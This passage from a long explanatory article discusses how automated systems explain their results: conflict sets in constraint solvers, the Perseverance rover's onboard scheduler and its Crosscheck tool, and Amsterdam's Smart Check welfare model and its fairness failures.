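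In the rota, requirements 1 to 3 conflict by themselves, so QuickXplain discards the other three after one test. It then finds that it can't drop any of the first three, so it returns them. If the manager had entered the list in reverse order, QuickXplain would have returned 1, 4 and 5 instead. Both answers are correct, but the order of the list determines which one the manager sees.

For n requirements and a conflict set of size k, *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives the largest number of solver calls as

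$$2k \log_2(n/k) + 2k$$

With 1,000 requirements and a conflict set of three, this takes about 56 calls instead of 1,000. With only six requirements, it saves few or no calls.

QuickXplain needs only a yes or no from each call, so it works with any program that can check consistency. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses a language model to look for contradictions among statements in ordinary English. Comparing 100 statements two at a time would take 4,950 calls and would still miss conflicts like the one among requirements 1, 2 and 3, any two of which are compatible. When a language model does the checking, though, the conflict set is only as reliable as the model's answers.

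### Explaining one step at a time

A conflict set of three requirements is easy to understand, but one of fifty may not be. A step-wise explanation divides the reasoning into small steps, each deriving a simple fact from a few of the user's requirements. In a Sudoku, one step might show that a cell must contain a 4, given the rules for one row and one column and the digits already in place, and the next step can then use that 4.

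The steps in a solver's proof are harder to follow because they can derive long clauses, some about auxiliary variables that the modelling software added and the user has never seen. But computing a step-wise explanation from scratch requires many solver calls, so Bleukx and colleagues start from the proof. They remove the steps that involve auxiliary variables, keep those that narrow the possible values of a single variable, replace the solver's internal constraints with the user's original ones, and trim whatever is unnecessary. This was up to 100 times faster than earlier methods and produced explanations of similar length, though length is only a rough guide to how well people understand them.

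Some conflicts don't divide into steps of this kind. Requirements 1, 2 and 3 of the rota don't put any particular person on a particular day until all three are combined, so the whole explanation is a single step. A person understands that step by counting places, and the count involves more than one variable.

The requirements in a conflict set can't all be met together, whichever solver found the set, but the set doesn't describe the solver's search. A manager would need that description to learn why the solver ran all night, but hardly needs it to learn why there is no rota.

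### Why one problem takes seconds and another takes days

Solvers usually report how many decisions, conflicts and restarts a search involved. A decision is a trial value. In a restart, the solver abandons its current trial values but keeps what it has learned. The number of conflicts is the most informative, because each conflict normally adds a clause to the proof, so the count roughly indicates the proof's length. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) notes that a minimum length for the proof implies a minimum running time for the solver.

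A search may have taken days because the proof was long, but the statistics don't show whether the solver missed a shorter one. One of the solvers in Green and colleagues' study identified a family of formulas as problems about placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved them impossible by showing that there were more rooks than rows. On a family of parity problems, which concern whether sums are odd or even, the specialised solver did about 323,000 times better than the established ones. Conflict-driven solvers can need exponentially long proofs for such problems, whereas the method for solving simultaneous equations handles them quickly. Settings also affect how long a search takes, even with the same method. Heule and colleagues first estimated that the Pythagorean search would take 300,000 processor hours, and cut this to 35,000 by tuning how their program chose numbers to split on.

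The size of a formula is also a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, generated 76,600 formulas from 766 hardware-checking problems by following each hardware design for 1 to 100 steps. Solving time grew in proportion to the number of steps for 333 of the problems and exponentially for 148. Most of the rest fell in between. Common measures of a formula's structure, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, did not distinguish the fast group from the slow one.

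A newer measure, the proofdoor, did better. A solver can work through a formula in sections, keeping a summary of each finished section so that it never has to go back. A proofdoor is the sequence of these summaries. The summaries stayed small for problems whose solving time grew in proportion to their size, and grew exponentially for problems whose solving time grew exponentially. Scrambling a formula, which doesn't change its meaning, made the summaries larger and the solving slower. This explanation is promising, but the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers had switched off several of the solver's usual features.

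General theory is of even less help with a particular problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version with three variables per clause, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The algorithm's exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but only for enormous formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every formula that fits in a computer. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven solvers in practice.

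### Believing an answer nobody understands

The refutation came with a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. Fortnow had not verified the argument himself, but he wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs for people to read. Mathematicians thus had good reason to believe the result before most of them could follow a proof of it.

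The Pythagorean result had no such follow-up when it appeared. Heule and colleagues called such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information", and left open whether a readable one exists. They did find a readable last step. Every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since 7,825 completes a Pythagorean triple with each pair, it can't go in either group. Anyone can check the two triples with a calculator, but the computation was the only known reason those four numbers always split that way.

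Checking a proof by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a difficult manuscript until every step seemed right. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow couldn't give any.

Belief in a checked answer is still warranted, in Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues' sense, because it depends on the answer being right. If the proof were wrong, the checker would reject it and we would no longer believe the answer.

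### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate shows that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula correctly describes the intended problem. Szeider warns in *PBLean* that a translation mistake can turn a problem that has solutions into constraints that have none. To guard against this, Heule and colleagues kept their translation program to 19 lines, short enough to check by hand. Szeider goes further and proves in Lean that the translation is correct, so the final theorem is about the original problem. Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it states what was intended. Szeider did this for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean statement was the intended one, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

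A formula can be compared with the exact definition of a mathematical problem, but most practical problems have no such definition. *RPX* (2026) certifies the changes that AI agents make when they reformulate optimisation problems. Its certificates relate one numerical model to another, so the translation from ordinary language into the first model needs separate validation.

Suppose the clinic needs only one person on Saturday, but the manager typed "two" by mistake. Cleo could work on Saturday, and Ana and Ben on Sunday, but the solver would report that no rota exists, and its certificate would pass every check.

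## The Perseverance rover's scheduler: explaining energy and computing time

The scheduler for NASA's Perseverance rover makes one quick pass through a Martian day's activities and may leave one out even when there was room for it. Unlike a constraint solver, which can prove that no valid rota exists, it can't prove that the activity was impossible to fit. Mission planners therefore want to know why the scheduler found no room and what they could change.

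Perseverance landed in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. Its scheduler decides when each activity happens, and so divides up battery energy, heating and time. Operators of earlier rovers mostly made these decisions by hand. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes how operators sent a sequence of commands that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period, with wide margins in case something ran late. On the earlier Curiosity rover, activities took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted, so much of the margin was wasted.

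The new scheduler has two versions that share the same core algorithm. Copilot runs on Earth and was in daily use by March 2021 (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). The onboard planner runs on the rover and took control on 5 October 2023. It revises the schedule during the day when an activity finishes early, runs late or fails.

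### One pass through the list

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the scheduling problem. Each activity has a priority, an expected duration, a range of permitted start times and a list of the equipment it needs. It may also depend on another activity, as photographs of a new location depend on the drive there. The scheduler places the activity with the highest priority at an acceptable time, then goes on to the next. It never moves or removes an activity once it is placed.

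Throughout the plan, the battery's charge must stay above a minimum, and the power in use must stay below a maximum. The rover's generator produces electricity constantly, but the computer uses more than the generator supplies even when awake and idle, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. Most activities need the computer awake, so the scheduler must also plan when the rover sleeps. It must plan heating as well, because motors and instruments must be warm before use, and warming them takes longer at colder times of day. Activities that need the same part warm can share the heating if they run close together.

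Suppose the first activity is a one-hour close-up of a rock, which needs the robotic arm and can start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00. The second is a one-hour drill check, which also needs the arm and has to start at 10:00. The scheduler puts the close-up at 10:00 and then can't schedule the drill check, because the arm is already in use. A person would move the close-up to 11:00, but the scheduler can't because it doesn't backtrack, meaning it doesn't go back and change earlier choices.

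The scheduler doesn't backtrack because the rover's computer is slow. It runs at 133 MHz, and about 90 software tasks share it (Gaines 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Agrawal and colleagues estimate that scheduling runs several thousand times slower there than on a typical laptop. Backtracking could mean redoing parts of the schedule many times, and the rover would have to stay awake and use energy while it did so. Copilot runs on much faster computers, but planners use it to predict what the rover will do, so it has to work the same way.

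The designers similarly saved computation in how the scheduler checks the battery. In *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover*, Chi, Chien and Agrawal (2020) compared ways of scheduling an activity along with the awake time it needs. One method calculates every start time the battery could support. Another, the probe method, tests only the time closest to the preferred one within each available interval. The probe method never accepts a time that would take the battery below its limit, but it can miss times that would have worked.

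In simulations with plans of 20 to 40 activities, the probe method fitted in about as many activities as the exact method and took about half as long. One reason the counts were similar is that finding room for a long activity can use up energy that several shorter ones needed. The team chose the probe method partly because its simpler code is easier to check.

If the energy predictions are right, every schedule stays within the battery limit. An activity's absence from a schedule shows only that the scheduler's method found no place for it.

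### When an activity stops fitting

Planners can usually see what is wrong with a badly placed activity by looking at the schedule, but it is harder to explain why an activity is missing. The team built a tool called Crosscheck to do this. It first finds the point in the scheduler's pass at which the activity would no longer have fitted.

Crosscheck uses a binary search, which halves the number of possibilities with each trial, to find the activity that leaves no room for the missing one. Suppose the missing activity comes after 32 others in priority order. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first 16 of them and then tries to add the missing one. If it fits, the activity blocking it is among the other 16, so the next trial includes the first 24. If it no longer fits, the next trial includes the first 20. If it then fits with 20, 22 and 23, the 24th activity is the one blocking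 it, and Crosscheck has found it in five trials.

*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) says that a planner can next change the constraints on the 24th activity, on an activity placed before it, or on the missing activity itself. Changing the 25th or any later activity shouldn't help, because the missing activity had already lost its place before those were placed. After a change, a later activity may also get in the way, which another run of Crosscheck would reveal.

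Halving the list is reliable only if, once an activity stops fitting, adding others never makes it fit again. Most additions take up time or energy, but some make another activity possible. Suppose a photograph requires the drill to be stowed, and the 5th and 18th activities can both stow it. In a trial with only the first 16 activities, the photograph might fail because the 5th didn't fit, even though the 18th would have stowed the drill. Crosscheck avoids this by ignoring the requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it. It also ignores a dependency on another activity until that activity is in the trial.

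Heating and awake time can cause the same difficulty, and Agrawal and colleagues describe no exception for them. For example, the missing activity might fit after any of the first 9 activities, but the 10th uses so much energy that the battery can't also warm the instrument. The 13th warms the same instrument, so the missing activity fits again until the 16th takes up the remaining time. Crosscheck's trials would include 16, 8, 12, 10 and 9 activities, and it would report the 10th.

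That answer is partly right, because the search always ends at a step where the activity goes from fitting to not fitting. But a planner who believed nothing after the 10th mattered would overlook the 16th, and moving the 16th might be enough. Running a trial for every step would remove the doubt. That would take 32 trials instead of five, which seems practical on the ground.

### Which constraints clash

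Crosscheck then looks for the reason at that step. The scheduler has already worked out when the activity could run under each of seven kinds of constraint: permitted start times, dependencies, equipment, the states the rover must be in, the states the activity changes, data storage and radio passes. If no time satisfies them all, Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the smallest group size where it finds a conflict.

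For example, an activity may have to start between 10:00 and 12:00, after a drive that ends at 11:30. It also can't overlap a radio pass, which rules out starting between 11:00 and 13:00. The start window and the drive allow 11:30 to 12:00, the start window and the radio pass allow 10:00 to 11:00, and the drive and the radio pass allow any time from 13:00. No start time satisfies all three constraints. Planners generally can't move a radio pass, but they could extend the start window beyond 13:00.

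A clash of three constraints can occur only when one of them has a gap in its permitted times, as the radio pass does here. Without gaps, checking pairs would be enough, because unbroken stretches of time that all overlap in pairs share a common moment. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest clash with more than three constraints.

The result is a minimal conflict set. QuickXplain could find one with fewer checks, but speed hardly matters here because seven constraints form only 127 possible groups. Unlike QuickXplain, Crosscheck reports every clash of the smallest size. But if there is a clashing pair and a separate clashing trio, the planner won't see the trio until they have fixed the pair.

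For the drill check, Crosscheck would report that the check's start time conflicts with its need for the arm, and that the close-up causes the conflict. The planner could then require the close-up to start at 11:00 or later, and both would fit. The explanation is faithful to what the scheduler did, and it is useful because the scheduler failed even though a workable plan existed.

Sometimes the constraints allow some times, but the scheduler rejects them when it adds sleep and heating. The battery might fall too low, the power draw might be too high, a nap might be too short, or a heater might have to run outside its permitted hours. The scheduler records the reason for rejecting each time, and Crosscheck shows all the different reasons.

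### What used the energy

No single activity is usually responsible for a shortage of energy. Crosscheck therefore lets the planner click on a moment in the day and see how much energy each item has used up to then, with the largest first. Agrawal and colleagues show the list for 08:50 in a sample plan:

| Item | Energy used (watt-seconds) | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Preheating for mobility | 836,223 | 54.0% |
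| Preheating for the arm | 582,893 | 37.6% |
| Preheating for the camera mast | 68,705 | 4.4% |
| Survival heating | 41,852 | 2.7% |
| Staying awake | 11,221 | 0.7% |
| Waking up and four activity groups | 8,809 | 0.6% |

Preheating the wheel motors and the arm accounts for about 92 per cent of the total. The four activity groups account for only half a per cent, so a planner would save almost no energy by dropping them all. Moving the drive to a warmer hour could save far more. The list doesn't include that saving, and the planner has to work out which activities required the preheating.

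A similar list for peak power includes only what is running at the chosen moment, because earlier power use doesn't count towards the present maximum. In the sample, the six entries at 09:50 add up to about 622 watts, again mostly for preheating.

The developers point out a flaw in the energy list. Suppose the rover drives at 08:00, naps until its battery is full at noon, and then lacks the energy for an activity at 15:00. The list still includes the morning's drive and its preheating, probably at the top, even though cancelling the drive wouldn't help because the battery would have been full at noon anyway. The figures are all correct, but the list is misleading as an explanation of the shortage. Agrawal and colleagues planned to show only the items that affect the charge at the chosen time.

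The developers tested Crosscheck with science planners weekly while building it. They report that the feedback was positive and that planners could usually tell from the tool's notes what to change. Some of the vocabulary, such as "valid intervals", was unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and new users needed training. This is reasonable evidence that planners found the tool useful, although it comes from the developers and includes no measured comparison with planners who didn't have it. Crosscheck was still one of the mission's tools in 2025, when Connell, Reich and colleagues described it in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* as a way to find failures before they happen on the rover.

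Crosscheck explains the schedule simulated on Earth. Connell and colleagues note that this simulation relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge, while the rover measures them. An activity that fits in the simulated schedule may therefore not fit on Mars, or the reverse, even if Crosscheck's explanation is correct.

### How long the scheduler thinks

The team also had to show that the scheduler would finish in time. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives a formula from 2017 for the amount of computation. With its terms collected, it has the form

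$$an + bn^2 + \left(8 + 128(1+p)^3\right)n^3$$

where n is the number of activities and p measures the amount of preheating. The values of a and b depend on p and on other details, such as how many time intervals the scheduler considers. If n doubles, the last term becomes eight times as large.

Much of this growth comes from checking the battery's charge. In the method Chi and colleagues describe as typical, the scheduler tests a start time by projecting the charge forward through everything already in the schedule. It may have to test as many start times as there are items in the schedule. In that case, the work grows with n² for one activity and with n³ for all of them. The probe method avoids much of this work by testing few start times.

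The onboard planner also keeps n small. Parjan and Gaines explain that operators can send it up to 100 activities, but it considers only a limited number at once. It takes others from a waiting list as activities finish.

The formula prompted a change that made sure the scheduler would always finish. To have an instrument warm by 10:00, the rover has to start heating early enough, but the heating time depends on when it starts. The first design solved this with root finding, which repeatedly improves a guess. The engineers replaced it with a table lookup, which takes a fixed amount of time. They then argued from the design, without a proof certificate, that the whole algorithm must finish because every other part also has a limited amount of input.

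A guarantee that the scheduler stops doesn't establish how long a run takes. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, estimate that a run takes less than 30 seconds and give 60 seconds as the firm upper bound. Gaines reports an average of 6 seconds over more than 6,500 runs in the planner's first year on Mars, and 8 seconds for the first schedule of each plan. These averages are reassuring, but they can't confirm the 60-second bound, which depends on the slowest run.

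An activity due to start immediately could miss its slot while the scheduler is running, so the scheduler doesn't place new activities in the next short stretch of the day. The team developed a model to predict how long each run would take, so that this stretch could be shorter when a quick run was likely. They decided the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing, and kept the length fixed. If the scheduler finishes early, a separate program that checks about once a second can still bring activities forward.

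Engineers who want to know what the scheduler did on Mars are also limited by how much data the rover can send home. Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per Martian day, averaging about 16, and each run goes through many partial schedules. The rover sends a summary that includes the final schedule and the starting conditions. On Earth, a diagnostic tool, test_gen, reruns the flight code from those conditions and records every step, along with the predicted battery charge and power use.

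MYCIN stored its reasoning trace, whereas test_gen recreates one afterwards. The recreated trace is faithful as long as the same code takes the same steps when it starts from the same conditions. It shows which steps the scheduler took, but not how long they ran on the rover, since that also depended on what the other tasks were doing.

### Tests, trials and training

The team had operated the rover with the old method for about 500 Martian days by the time they tested the onboard planner, so they had real plans and measurements to work with. Most tests checked one capability at a time. In an example from Parjan and Gaines, activity C may run only if A succeeds and B finishes. The engineer deliberately made A fail. The planner correctly dropped C and still ran two later activities whose rules let them run without C.

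Reich and Chien count 182 completed test cases and 59 reports of problems found in testing. Engineers ran most of the tests in a software simulation and some on a nearly identical rover on Earth. Heating caused particular trouble. The team dropped a plan to test large numbers of randomly varied situations, reasoning that real flight data had made it unnecessary. That decision is defensible for ordinary days on Mars, but it leaves unusual combinations of conditions less thoroughly tested. Chien (2022) points out in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that software has none.

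The team then gave the planner control of the real rover in three stages between May and July 2023. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls the first stage a "toe dip". It lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second stage added sleep, heating and radio passes. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a whole Martian day with real scientific work. A full rehearsal on the duplicate rover followed in August.

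More than 150 staff took a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. Even after the planner launched in October 2023, it at first had to keep activities in a fixed order and could only shift them or change their length. The team later let it reorder activities and add optional ones.

The team also agreed in advance on what would make them go back to the old method. Most of the criteria in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concern planning shifts that run too long. The heating criterion was stricter but less formal, and said the team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

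According to Chien's account of the mission, by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, with 10,688 scheduling runs and 11,864 user-requested activities. No anomaly had made the team return to the old method, though they did return to it for planned reasons, including a period when the Sun lay between Earth and Mars, and for a software update.

Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system by early 2025, most for problems that the team caught on the ground. Gaines reports two faults in the first year that made the rover lose an activity. The planner also works on top of older protections, including monitors for battery charge and temperature that also guard against human mistakes. The record is therefore strong evidence that the rover is safe with the planner in control, but weaker evidence that the planner would be safe without those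 protections.

### What the trust rests on

Most of the reason to trust the onboard planner came from testing and its record on Mars. Without Crosscheck, it would have run the same code with the same battery limit, but human planners would have taken longer to work out why activities were missing. Dozens of problems might have reached Mars without the tests, and Crosscheck was not designed to find them. It explains how the scheduler applied its constraints, so it can't show that a heater will respond as the software predicts.

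The engineers give a similar account. Parjan and Gaines attribute operators' trust to thorough testing. Waldram writes that trust was established once operators were used to the constraints, developers had checked how the ground model represented those constraints, and the mission was saving time and energy. Chien's 2022 paper describes the explanation tool as helping the ground team, separately from the methods for verifying the software. These accounts come from people who built and tested the system, and no experiment separated the effect of explanations on trust from the effect of good results.

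Explanation did more to support a different claim, that operators can find out why an activity is missing and fix the plan before sending it. It also helped them form the right expectations of the planner. The planner starts about nine in ten activities as early as their constraints allow, even when waiting would use less energy. Hazelrig and colleagues say that experienced operators had expected it to save heating and awake time wherever it could, and the team trained operators to expect early starts instead. Without this explanation of the planner's general behaviour, operators might have taken the early starts for faults and gone back to the old method, an example of what Lee and See call disuse.

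Some behaviour remained hard to explain. The engineers had to work around limits in the rover's hardware and existing software, and users can't see these workarounds. The mission was also using three power models that it had not reconciled. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics, and that operators put up with feeling helpless only because the benefits are so large. Those benefits are good evidence that the planner works well on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a rare fault.

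## Amsterdam's welfare check: a readable model that was still unfair

The city of Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to allocate investigators' time, much as the Perseverance scheduler allocates battery energy. Smart Check scored each new application for welfare benefits. Applications that scored above a threshold went to staff who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. These investigations can delay payments, and by the city's figures more than half of them find no wrongdoing.

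The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is paid too much has to repay the excess. The city also had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

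Amsterdam therefore chose a model that people could read, tested it for bias and consulted welfare recipients. It also gave the model's code to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published an investigation with MIT Technology Review and Trouw in June 2025.

### One curve per feature

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model whose score is a sum of separate parts. Each feature, such as the applicant's assets, has its own curve, which gives the amount that any value of the feature adds to the score or takes away. An EBM can also include joint terms for a few pairs of features. In general,

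$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where p is the risk score, between 0 and 1, β₀ is a fixed starting value, each f_j is the curve for one feature and each f_jk is a joint term. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 0.5 and rises as p rises.

Training begins with a flat curve for each feature. The algorithm cycles through the features many times, making a small change to one feature's curve at a time to reduce the model's errors. Because each change involves only one feature, the changes for that feature add up to a single curve that anyone can plot. The algorithm then adds joint terms for the pairs of features that reduce the remaining errors most.

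Smart Check had 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Here is an invented applicant, scored by an invented model with only four:

| Part of the score | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.30 |
| Assets | €4,200 | +0.45 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.30 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes | −0.25 |
| Monthly income | €600 | +0.10 |
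| Assets and addresses jointly | €4,200 and 3 | +0.15 |
| **Total** | | **+0.45** |

The total converts to a risk score of 1/(1 + e^−0.45), or about 0.61. Smart Check's threshold was 0.56, so this applicant would be investigated. Suppose a single address contributes −0.05 and makes the joint term zero. With one address instead of three, the total would be −0.05 and the score 0.49, so the applicant would not be investigated.

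The contributions are exact because the model calculates the score by adding them. With an opaque model, someone has to estimate afterwards how much each feature mattered. But the table is exact only about how the model calculates the score. If people with low incomes also tend to have few assets, training might attribute the same pattern to either feature, and the contributions would still add up to the score.

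### The argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate, since simple and complex methods often do about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. Her example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

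One reply is that readability can reduce accuracy. A single pixel or sound sample means little by itself, so models for images and speech can't easily be sums of readable curves. Even with meaningful features, an EBM can miss a pattern that depends on three of them at once. Another reply is that a model with many features may not be readable. A person can study the curves for 15 features, and even their 105 possible pairs, but 1,000 features have almost half a million pairs.

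Smart Check used a small number of meaningful features, and Rudin's argument is strongest in such cases. Smart Check's failure is therefore poor evidence for using an opaque model instead. An opaque model would have learned from the same records and been harder for the city to inspect.

### What the model learned from

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with these data. The first is that each application was labelled by whether it was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. If caseworkers had wrongly applied the label more often to one group, the model would have learned to do the same. Its curves would have shown what it had learned, but not that the caseworkers were mistaken.

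The second problem is that more than half of the training cases carried this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7 per cent of real applicants do, and that the two populations are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, in the training data. Among real applicants, the odds are

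$$1.27 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. An applicant whose score looked like a 56 per cent risk would in fact need investigating about one time in eleven. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of needless investigations, and Lighthouse Reports conclude that the threshold was probably too low.

### Which wrong flags to count

The city also had to decide what it meant by fair. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model, where a wrong flag means selecting someone whose application needed no investigation:

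| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigation.

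That choice leaves other differences in place. The table implies that 40.3 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, against 53.0 per cent of Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15 per cent of each group, it would flag 37 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed none. A more accurate model could reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports go too far in saying that reducing it on one measure always increases it on another. But the four measures cannot all be equal across the groups if the groups differ in the share of people who need investigating and the model still flags some people wrongly.

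All of these figures also depend on investigators' judgments about which flags were wrong. If investigators were harsher on one group, some of that group's wrong flags would be counted as correct.

### Correcting the first model

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

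The model's 15 features did not include gender or nationality. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender, but leaving out gender and nationality was not enough to make this model fair. Other features can be associated with nationality, and a curve for addresses or assets does not show which groups tend to have which values.

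The city then changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that didn't deserve investigation. Suppose many non-Western applicants have several addresses. Those who needed no investigation now count for more, so the curve gives a lower score to anyone with several addresses, whatever their nationality.

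After this correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But it also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, by a wider margin than the original model had. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this would be hard to detect.

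In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model selected applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims came from tests before the pilot.

### The pilot

The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ended that summer. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

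Accounts differ on whether caseworkers judged the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed each one at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare them. The Algorithm Register fits the second account better, because it describes an enforcement employee checking applications after the model had labelled them. A check by someone who already knows the label isn't an independent comparison. If the city had only earlier cases to compare with, a change in who was applying could explain part of any difference in results.

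Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than the old process to pick out applications that deserved one. But the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags. The journalists' conclusion is better supported, because they published group-by-group results that the city had calculated for them, while the city's summary gives no figures. Still, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

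The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. A badly chosen threshold could explain the extra investigations, but the reversal is harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of them. A 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. With twice as many people wrongly flagged, the figure would be about 4 per cent. This may help to reconcile the journalists' finding with the city's view that its bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists measured a difference in this pilot, whereas the city wanted to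 know whether the model would continue to discriminate.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

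### What people could check by reading it

The journalists received several versions of the model and created a hypothetical applicant to see what score it would give. With an EBM, they could also trace a high score to particular features. This kind of inspection can expose serious mistakes. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a related model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors knew it would be wrong to treat asthma patients as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them.

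Someone reading Smart Check's curves could similarly have objected to any that looked absurd or unjust. But to find out whether the model wrongly flagged more women, the journalists needed the outcomes of real applications, sorted by gender. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent it tests to run, which would have worked just as well on an opaque model. The city returned totals for eight demographic groupings, from before and after the reweighting.

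Simpler systems have the same limitation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a rule-based program that helped choose which students the Dutch education agency checked between 2012 and 2023. The program had simple rules but still contributed to indirect discrimination.

The case provides much less evidence about whether the explanations helped staff. The city trained employees to use the model's information and warned them against trusting it too much, but the investigation measured whom the model flagged, not how employees used its explanations.

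### Whether to score applicants at all

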